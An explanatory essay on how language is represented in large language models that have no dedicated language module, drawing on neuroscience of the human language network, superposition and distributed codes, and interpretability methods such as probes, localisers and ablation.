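# How language is represented in a neural network with no dedicated language module

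## What it means for a network to have no language module

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, using settings learned from examples. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. These models now write grammatical prose in many languages, keep a story in order, answer questions and adjust their tone to the reader. Their developers don't write a grammar or a dictionary into them or set aside any part of them for language.

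A module is a part of a system that does one kind of job and that an engineer could remove or change with little effect on the other parts. For example, a printer is a module of a computer system because spreadsheets still work when it is unplugged. Whether a language model has a language module depends on what "has" means and how broadly one defines language.

### What one polite request takes

Using the French sentence "Pourriez-vous m'envoyer les clés ?" (roughly "Could you send me the keys?") takes several kinds of knowledge. The words have to suit the situation. *Envoyer* (send) fits keys that must travel from somewhere else, while *passer* (pass) would do for keys at the far end of the table, and the *clés* may open a door or decrypt a file. The grammar also has to be correct. The verb ends in *-iez* because its subject is *vous*, and *me* shortens to *m'* and goes before the infinitive.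 The sentence is literally a question about ability but is meant as a request, so someone who replied "yes, I could" and sent nothing would have missed the point. *Vous* is used for several people or for one person the speaker treats formally. To a friend, the speaker would say "Pourrais-tu m'envoyer les clés ?"

These requirements have to be met together, because the verb comes before its pronoun here and the ending *-iez* is written before *vous*. Anything that writes this sentence from left to right must have decided how formally to address the other person by the end of the first word, and the verb ending expresses that decision.

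The usual names for the two groups of skills come from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, how word parts combine, which words fit which slots, and how words make sentences. In one of the paper's examples, "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", the verb agrees with "dogs" although "bedroom" is nearer. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding, none of which is specific to language.

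In the French request, matching *-iez* to *vous* is formal, while knowing that the keys are elsewhere and that a stranger should be addressed as *vous* is functional. The distinction is not clear-cut, though. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal and general conceptual knowledge as functional, so a word like *clés* involves both. They also allow that working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words can be either, depending on the kind of inference.

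They drew the distinction partly to describe a gap in the models of the time, which they argued had nearly mastered the form of English but were inconsistent in using it. One model trained on about as much text as a child might hear scored 86% on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, while people scored 89%. Yet models that could handle the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax had improved, the semantics had too. The evidence about use is now dated, since their examples of arithmetic failures come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reported markedly better reasoning in newer models. But the distinction would still be a useful way to sort tasks for a model that was equally good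 at all of them.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction between formal and functional competence needs further justification, and that separate mechanisms in an adult brain would not show that language and thought develop separately in a person. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat "formal" and "functional" as labels for tasks until someone finds two corresponding mechanisms inside a model.

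### What a transformer contains

Almost every large language model is a transformer. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or fragments of words; "Pourriez" might be one token or several, depending on the model's vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. Each position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's vector and that every layer reads from and adds to.

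Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at the rest. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then one layer, leaving out some rescaling, does this:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij} W^h x_j$$

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

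In the first line, each head $h$ computes weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ that determine how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$ up to and including itself, and a learned matrix $W^h$ determines what it takes. The second line operates on the result. Because each component adds its output to those before it, the input to any component is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, as Hanna and colleagues point out. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

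If the vocabulary splits the French verb after "Pourr", the next token could be "iez", as in the formal "Pourriez-vous" ("could you"), or "ais", as in the informal "Pourrais-tu". If the message opened with "Madame", an attention head can carry information about that word to the current position, where it raises the score of "iez". The network's design does not label this information as grammar or as politeness.

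Training does not label anything as language either. The training program hides the next token, takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes an error, $-\log p$. It then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The error is the same kind of number for a misspelling, a false date or an over-familiar *tu*.

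The architecture has no component designed specifically for language. The attention heads and MLPs that process French also process Python code, chess notation and columns of numbers. Designers also don't reserve individual units, such as coordinates of the residual stream or neurons inside an MLP, for linguistic categories such as verbs. The closest thing to a linguistic component is the token vocabulary, which developers derive from text, but it also includes digits and brackets.

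### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that a language model has no language module may mean that nobody built one in. This is true of standard models, as their design shows. Mahowald and colleagues call building modules in "architectural modularity". It exists in composite systems, such as a language model connected to a calculator or a separate memory store. The whole language model can then be seen as the system's language module, but it is still undivided inside. A mixture-of-experts model is harder to classify. It replaces single MLPs with sets of "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so it is divided by design. But training normally determines what each expert handles, and no one has to designate one for language.

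They may mean instead that no module emerged during training. This does not follow from the design, because identical components can come to do different jobs. Mahowald and colleagues cite non-language networks in which modular structure emerged without being built in. Transformers could also develop modules, since different heads can attend to different things. Only experiments on trained models can show whether a module emerged, and the answer may differ between models. Hanna and colleagues treated the question as open, compared the components behind ten tasks in five models, and got a mixed result.

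The strongest reading of "no language module" is that language cannot be separated from other abilities in any network. Showing that a given model mixes them would not establish this. A network can store many features across the same units and still keep them distinct enough for a researcher to change one without affecting the others. A network may also mix abilities only because nothing in its training rewarded keeping them separate. A single system in which language could be cleanly separated from everything else would refute the general claim.

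A network designed without a language module may still contain a part that handles language, though its location can't be looked up in the design. People often conclude from the design alone that no such part exists, and this mistake matters for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour by pointing to something inside it.

### Two older pictures of a language part

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of a language module in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He classed language with the senses as one of the mind's input systems. These systems are fast and automatic, and each handles one kind of input. They are also "informationally encapsulated", which means they cannot use the person's other beliefs or desires. A French speaker hears "Pourriez-vous" as French whether or not she wants to, but she would need general thought, which Fodor did not consider modular,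 to work out what the person talking to her wants. A transformer's architecture does not impose encapsulation, because each component reads a stream to which all the earlier components have contributed. A group of components might still behave as if it were encapsulated, but that would be a result of training.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described a looser arrangement in *The Language-Agency*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined the mind as many simple agents grouped into agencies, and he divided the language system into three regions. The top region contains agents concerned specifically with words, the bottom contains all the agencies that words affect, and the middle contains the processes by which words evoke memories and expectations. The language-agency has a special role because it controls the memory systems of other agencies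 as well as its own. Minsky presented this as a guess. His account fits the definition of a module badly because, although one could perhaps locate the agents for words, removing them would deprive every other agency of something that calls up its knowledge.

### The human language network

The human brain is the obvious candidate for a system that handles language separately. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev describe a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond to spoken, written and signed language, during both comprehension and production.

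Researchers find these areas with a localiser. A person lies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity, and reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" in one condition and pronounceable nonsense such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome" in another. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network. Researchers run the localiser on each person separately because the areas vary slightly in location between people, and averaging over many brains blurs them with neighbouring areas.

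Researchers then measure the same brain areas during other activities. In the comparison that Fedorenko and colleagues present, these areas responded at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic task, and little or not at all to music, arithmetic, computer code and reasoning about other people's minds. People whose brain damage falls mainly on these areas lose much of their language but can keep their mathematics, general reasoning and social skills. Mahowald and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which people with semantic dementia can still speak but lose everyday knowledge, such as the colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even when the test uses pictures.

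The brain's language areas respond somewhat when healthy people judge the meaning of pictures, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that patients with severe aphasia (loss of language through brain damage) do this task normally. Activity in an area during a task therefore does not show that the task depends on it, which matters for anyone studying artificial networks.

Internally, the network looks much less modular. Fedorenko and colleagues find that every area handles both syntax and word meaning. The network also doesn't handle everything most people would call language. It responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, so following how the sentences in a paragraph connect must depend on other areas. Fedorenko and colleagues call the word "language" in the network's name an approximation. For the French request, one would expect the network to process *-iez*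 and *m'envoyer*, and the separate areas people use to infer what others think and want to help them interpret the question as a request.

### Objections to the network

Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, argue that understanding language takes more than retrieving and combining words. For example, a listener has to grasp that "It is cold in here" is often a request to close the window. They also note that patients with strokes in the thalamus, far below the cortex, often have trouble with words and their meanings, which suggests that deeper structures contribute too. They conclude that a single, unified language area or network is a misconception. Much of their disagreement with Fedorenko and colleagues is about how broadly to define "language". Fedorenko and colleagues also hold that real conversation needs other networks, but they don't call those networks linguistic.

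Other critics object to the method. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, criticise the reliance on fMRI selectivity and a "monolithic" view of the network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the localiser circular because it defines the network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for selectivity. They also argue that averaging makes the network look more isolated than it is, and ask whether anyone would expect it to understand text if it were cut out and kept in a vat. Fedorenko (2025), replying on Bluesky, agreed that many parts of the brain respond to language, but said the network is distinctive because linguistic input alone drives it.

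The charge of circularity seems the weaker of the two. Choosing brain areas by contrasting sentences with nonsense does not guarantee that those areas will be inactive during arithmetic, and Fedorenko and colleagues use separate data to choose the areas and to measure them. In newer work that avoids the contrast, Cory Shain and Fedorenko looked only at which parts of each brain rise and fall in activity together, in more than 1,900 scans according to Stanford University (2026). They could identify the network even in people who were resting or doing a puzzle. Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network* (2026) reports that the network varied from person to person but kept its shape within each person across tasks. The method does not depend on the localiser, but the work is not from an independent research group, since Fedorenko is an author here too. The finding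 also does not bear on the vat, because a stable network can still be far from sufficient for understanding a request.

In *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language*, Murphy (2026) argues that the ability of people with aphasia to think after losing language does not show that language is no part of thought, just as a blind person's ability to hear does not show that vision is not a sense. In one example, a row of balls is coloured white, yellow, green, blue, green, green, orange, green. An English speaker told to take "the third green ball" takes the one just left of the orange ball, because the phrase groups as third [green ball]. She does not take the third ball in the row, although it is also green. For Murphy, syntax shapes the instruction itself, and tests such as card sorting would never reveal the loss of that kind of thinking. Someone with aphasia might still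 find the same ball another way, but the example does limit what the aphasia evidence proves. Much thought survives without language, which is enough to refute the claim that the two are completely inseparable, but some thought may not survive.

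## How one network can hold many linguistic features in the same units

The areas of the human language network are fairly separate from the rest of the brain, but each handles both syntax and word meaning. A language model may mix its functions even more, using the same numbers to choose a word, inflect it and set its tone. A much smaller network shows how features can share numbers and still be distinguishable.

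### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, a network stores each word in a separate unit, or simple computing element. In a distributed code, each word is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many words. Ten on/off units can hold ten words in a local code, but they have 1,024 possible patterns of activity.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, worked out what a network gains by using patterns. One of their cases is the position of a dot on a surface. Each unit responds to dots inside its own circular zone, the zones overlap, and the set of active units identifies the position. One might expect small zones to be more precise, but large ones are better. A moving dot crosses more boundaries when the zones are large, and each crossing changes the set of active units. With $n$ units and zones of radius $r$ in a space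 of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy $a$ grows as

$$a \propto n r^{k-1}$$

so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. A local code, with one small zone per unit and no overlap, only reaches an accuracy proportional to the $k$th root of $n$. The advantage disappears if many dots are present at once, because each zone then contains several dots and the active units no longer show where they are. Sharing therefore suits sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

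Overlapping patterns also let a network generalise. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas is similar, the network will tend to treat gorillas as onion-eaters too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, liking onions becomes attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes. Grammatical learning should generalise in the same way. What a network learns about the pronoun in *m'envoyer* ("send me") can carry over to *m'apporter* ("bring me") if the two verbs have similar patterns.

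The overlap is a nuisance when similar items need different treatment, as with "cat" and "cot", which look alike but have unrelated meanings. Hinton and colleagues showed that a distributed code can handle this as well. In their design, each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words, such as all the words beginning with "ca", and sends input to every piece of meaning that belongs to any word in the set. A piece of meaning turns on only if all the active middle units send it input. The probability that a wrong piece turns on is

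$$f = \left(1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right)^u$$

where $p$ is the share of words that have that piece of meaning, $w$ is the number of words in each set, and $u$ is the number of active middle units. With sets of 20 words and ten active units, a piece of meaning found in 1% of words turns on wrongly about once in 40 million cases. If 10% of words have it, the error rate rises to 23%, so this scheme also depends on sparsity.

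Hinton and colleagues then trained a small network of this kind on 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings, and it got 99.9% right. Removing one middle unit typically made errors slightly more common for several words without wiping out any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers compared this to deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may read "peach" aloud as "apricot". When they damaged the connections with random noise and retrained the network on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out, because every connection had helped to store every word. This 80-unit network is weak evidence about how large language models respond to damage, which researchers have to test directly.

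A network with distributed codes can still have modules. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each. They called such codes "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So finding that a language model stores words as distributed patterns would not settle whether it has a language module.

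### The case for dedicated units

Some psychologists think that brains rely on local codes more than this account suggests. Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that single neurons may stand for familiar words, objects or people. Part of his evidence was that some neurons respond very selectively, such as one found in a macaque in 1969 that responded to pictures of hands.

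In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They cited an estimate that each neuron in the hippocampus and nearby areas responds to 50 to 150 objects. They also asked what counts as one thing. Bowers will see a particular slice of breakfast toast only once, so he can't have a neuron for it in advance, and a neuron for toast in general would not distinguish the many kinds of toast.

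Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replied that his theory covers only familiar categories, so a person needs a unit for a particular tulip only if she can tell it from other tulips. This answers the objection about objects encountered only once, but leaves open how finely to divide the categories. Plaut and McClelland argued that any level of division would leave out distinctions that sometimes matter.

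Bowers has a better argument from short-term memory. Suppose four units code one word as 1100 and another as 0011. If both words are active together, the combined pattern is 1111. Words coded as 1010 and 0101 would produce the same pattern, so it would not identify which pair was active. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) tested networks that had to repeat lists of made-up three-sound words in order. Each network had 200 internal units. One learned 30 of the 1,000 possible words, and another learned 300. Both could repeat lists of familiar words, but only the one with the larger vocabulary could repeat lists of new ones. It had also developed units that each coded for one item, although most researchers had assumed that generalisation depended on distributed codes.

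No network can have a dedicated unit for a word that was not in its training data, so those units presumably stood for parts of words, such as single sounds. Plaut and McClelland define a code as local or distributed only relative to a set of items, so a unit for the letter *t* is local for letters but distributed for words. They also expected the code a network learns to vary with its task, with more active units per item where similar inputs need similar outputs and fewer where they don't. A language model has to handle both cases, because verb endings follow patterns while the link between most short words and their meanings is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the whole model to use the same kind of code.

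### Features as directions

In a large language model, the items of interest are not just words. A feature is a property of the input or the planned output that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the reader is a stranger". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, adopted the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal vectors. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the vector is the sum

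$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a similar example with images, in which the sum of a network's vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball is approximately its vector for a picture of both.

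Directions are also convenient for the next layer, because most components begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. A weighted sum is a dot product, which measures how far a vector points in a given direction, so a component can read a feature in one step. Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and mostly used "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

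A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than $m$ features must give some of them overlapping directions. Superposition means storing this many features in directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others.

### Three features in two dimensions

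The smallest useful example puts three features on a flat plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each of these directions has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with each direction and replaces negative results with zero, a common step in neural networks called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

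| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | $w_1$ | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | $w_1 + w_2$ | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the readout is perfect, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and each reads as zero.

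Sharing works best when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. A network that gave two features their own axes and dropped the third would be wrong on about a third of the inputs that contain any of the features. If each feature is present in half of all inputs, 57% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, and sharing works badly.

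Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements during training. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so the network learned to suppress it by subtracting a small amount before the ReLU. Networks with no ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

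Whether features can be recovered depends on the readout as well as on their directions. In the three-feature example, a non-linear readout that assumes at most two features are active could recover their strengths exactly, because each sector of the plane lies between just two of the directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear readout can recover from features that need a non-linear one.

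### How many directions there are

A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage and colleagues note. If overlap is the dot product of two directions of length one, a standard argument from random directions shows that $m$ dimensions can hold at least about $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with no two overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$. For 4,096 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.2, which means angles of at least 78 degrees, that is about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions.

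The number depends heavily on the tolerance. With a limit of 0.1, the same formula guarantees only about 28,000 directions, though careful placement can do better than random choice. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) also gives a lower limit on overlap. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the largest overlap can't fall below about $\sqrt{1/m}$, which is 1/64 here. Sets in which every pair has the same minimal overlap can contain at most $m(m+1)/2$ directions, or about 8.4 million.

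A model therefore has room for a great many linguistic features, but the number that can be active at once is more tightly limited. If 100 features with random directions are active at full strength, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16. With 1,000 active, it is about 0.5, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real signal.

### What later work confirmed and revised

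Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in toy networks with artificial data, but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Liu and colleagues provide the best support from language models. They reasoned that if features overlap about as little as geometry allows, the squared interference between them should shrink in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the error caused by overlap. This prediction held in their toy networks across a wide range of feature frequencies, and in four families of open language models.

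This evidence applies most directly to token vectors, since a model has to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. It is less informative about features such as politeness in the middle layers, because nobody has a complete list of those features to count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

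Many MLP neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often took this as a sign of superposition, but that argument has become weaker because a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions do not overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons help represent both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether a given kind of readout can recover the features. A polysemantic neuron does not meet this definition by itself.

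Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues built toy networks that computed absolute values in superposition, and suggested that real networks might be noisily simulating much larger ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns against inferring this by counting dimensions, because several mechanisms could let a layer handle more features than it has dimensions. It also notes that a layer can have a tiny average error per operation and still fail on most inputs. The idea that real networks simulate larger ones remains plausible, but supporting it requires evidence about what a particular layer does.

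### When "localised" depends on the axes

A feature's direction can be spread across every coordinate of a vector. Suppose a model represents formal address as a direction in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and each entry of that direction is either +1/64 or −1/64. The direction has length one, but each coordinate contributes only 1/4,096 of its squared length, so someone inspecting the coordinates one by one would barely notice the feature. A component could still read it at full strength by taking a single dot product with that direction.

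The choice of coordinates in the residual stream is largely arbitrary. An engineer could rotate the whole space so that the formality direction lay along the first coordinate, and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read from the stream. The model would give the same outputs, but the formality feature would occupy one coordinate instead of 4,096.

MLP neurons are different because the network applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the space before that step would change what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Features still often fail to do so.

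The claim that a language model "localises" politeness could mean that a single direction represents politeness or that a few MLP neurons do, and either can be true without the other. If removing a few coordinates has no effect, politeness could still have a definite place in the model, as a direction spread across many coordinates.

### Looking for the directions

Researchers usually don't know a model's features in advance. A common way to look for them is to train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector $h$ from the model and turns it into a long list of numbers $z$, often many times longer than $h$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

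$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

In the basic version, training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$. These entries are called latents, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction. A researcher reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a label, such as "formal French".

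The method assumes that real features are sparse and additive, and it can produce neat results even when it has not found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So a latent with a sensible label is only a candidate feature until an experiment shows that the model uses it.

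Several of the known failures distort linguistic categories in particular:

- In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several latents, so "plural noun" might become separate latents for plural animals and plural tools.
- In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one's work. A latent for plural nouns might stay silent on "dogs" because a latent for that word already covers it.
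- Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn different sets of latents.
- Some of the original vector is missing from the rebuilt one. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter", and it may contain features that the autoencoder never found.

The researcher also chooses the size of the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used autoencoders to estimate how many features toy networks stored, in cases where the true number was known. The estimates got worse when the penalty was extreme, or when the list was too short or long enough to cause splitting. The true number isn't known for a real language model, so a count of its "French features" depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

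Overlap also makes connections harder to study. Two features may appear connected because their directions happen to overlap, even though the connection does nothing useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it responds to one example.

### Why training permits sharing

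Training reduces a single prediction error. Changes that help with verb endings or with facts about keys all lower that error, and they can alter the same weights. If overlapping directions let the model represent another useful feature with only a little interference, the error falls and training keeps the change.

Brains have physical constraints that this kind of training leaves out. A long connection between neurons takes up space, and active neurons use energy. In a transformer, a weight between any residual-stream coordinate and any MLP neuron is one entry in a matrix, and distance has no meaning within a layer. The standard training error doesn't penalize active neurons either. Plaut and McClelland listed the absence of metabolic constraints among the ways the older networks differed from brains, and ordinary language-model training also lacks these constraints.

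Developers often use weight decay, a mild penalty that shrinks the weights at each training step. Liu and colleagues found that it strongly affected sharing in their toy networks. Networks trained with little weight decay represented nearly all the features, with overlaps, while those trained with a lot represented about as many features as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. How much a network shares therefore depends on the details of training as well as on its design. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) suggests that sharing also affects the course of learning, because mixing features across dimensions evens out how they are learned.

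The residual stream makes features easy to share, because a feature that one layer writes there is available to all later layers, whether they use it for grammar, word choice or tone. A model that detects "Madame" at the start of a message does not need to store separate copies of that fact to choose the verb ending, the pronoun and the sign-off.

Training can still separate features. Overlap causes the most error when two features are often active together but vary independently, as formality and topic do in letters. Giving these features directions at right angles reduces that error, so training favors it. In principle, training could also separate larger groups of features, or even whole abilities, if mixing them caused enough errors.

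## How researchers test where a linguistic ability is located

Because a feature can be spread over thousands of coordinates, researchers look for it by running experiments on the trained model. Some experiments only record the model's internal vectors. Others change those vectors and measure the effect on the output. This is harder, but it is the only way to learn whether the model uses the information in the vectors.

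### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To test for parts of speech, they run the model on many sentences, save the vector for each word at one layer, and label it "noun", "verb" and so on. They train the probe on some of these examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe gives each label $k$ the score

$$w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

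where $h$ is the model's vector and training sets $w_k$ and $b_k$. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer.

High accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning more than the model's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In the version that *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) describes, each word gets one of 17 random labels in place of its real part of speech. "Keys" might be label 4 wherever it appears. These labels mean nothing to the model, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The useful number is the difference:

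$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower accuracy, because it has higher selectivity, meaning a larger gap between the two scores. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on parts of speech. They also found that one layer of ELMo, an older language model, gave about the same accuracy as a random baseline but much higher selectivity, so a researcher comparing only accuracy would have missed what the layer had learned.

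Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can decode a lot of information even from random features. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. A probe that fails is not very informative either, because the property may be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A selective probe shows that a property can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. For example, a vector might encode that the previous sentence ended in an exclamation mark, even if nothing later in the network uses that information to choose between *tu* and *vous*.

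### Localiser contrasts

The localiser that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas also works as a recipe for models. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every residual-stream coordinate at the output of every layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 such units. For each one, they computed a Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the values:

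$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of examples. The units with the highest $t$ make up the "language network". The top 1% is about 1,310 units in this model.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to a narrower contrast, between grammatical sentences and nearly identical ungrammatical ones. It compares the size of each activation and ignores the sign.

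Taking the top 1% always produces a set of units, even if the two groups of inputs don't differ meaningfully. Researchers therefore need to check that they get the same units with new examples. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split their data in half and ran the test on each half separately. The two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. When they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance.

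Even when a response is reliable, the localiser can't show what caused it. Sentences differ from non-word strings in grammar, but also in meaning, in how familiar their tokens are and in how predictable the next token is, and any of these differences could produce the response.

A localiser can also pick units that the task doesn't depend on. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units for reasoning about other minds by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard and easy sums. They then disabled the most responsive 1% of units, the least responsive 1%, or a random 1%, in 16 models. Disabling the most responsive units did no more damage than disabling the least responsive or random ones, and on one mathematics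 test, disabling the least responsive units did the most damage. Twenty stories is a small sample for ranking more than 100,000 units, so better materials might give a better result. Even so, researchers have to disable the units a localiser picks to find out whether the task depends on them.

### Ablation

Ablation means disabling part of a model to see what fails. Researchers choose a unit, replace its activation while the model runs, and measure the change in performance. They can replace the activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input, which is usually called activation patching.

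Setting a unit's activation to zero can break a model for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. Suppose an MLP neuron has an activation of 10.4 when the subject is plural and 10.0 when it is singular. Setting it to either the average, 10.2, or zero removes the information about number, but zero moves the activation by about 25 times the difference between singular and plural. Training adjusted the later layers to values near 10, so zero gives them an input unlike any they have received before. If the output becomes nonsense, the researcher can't tell whether the lost information or the unusual value caused it.

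An average can be unrealistic too. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its average might be 5, a value it never takes. Patching instead uses an activation from a real input. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The key on the cabinet". If the model now favours "is" over "are", the neuron carries information about grammatical number.

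Patching may give the model a mixture of values from two sentences that no single sentence would produce, even though each value is realistic. It also tests only what differs between the two sentences. If both are in English, a neuron that activates for English text has the same activation in both, so swapping its value changes nothing, even if the model would fail without that neuron.

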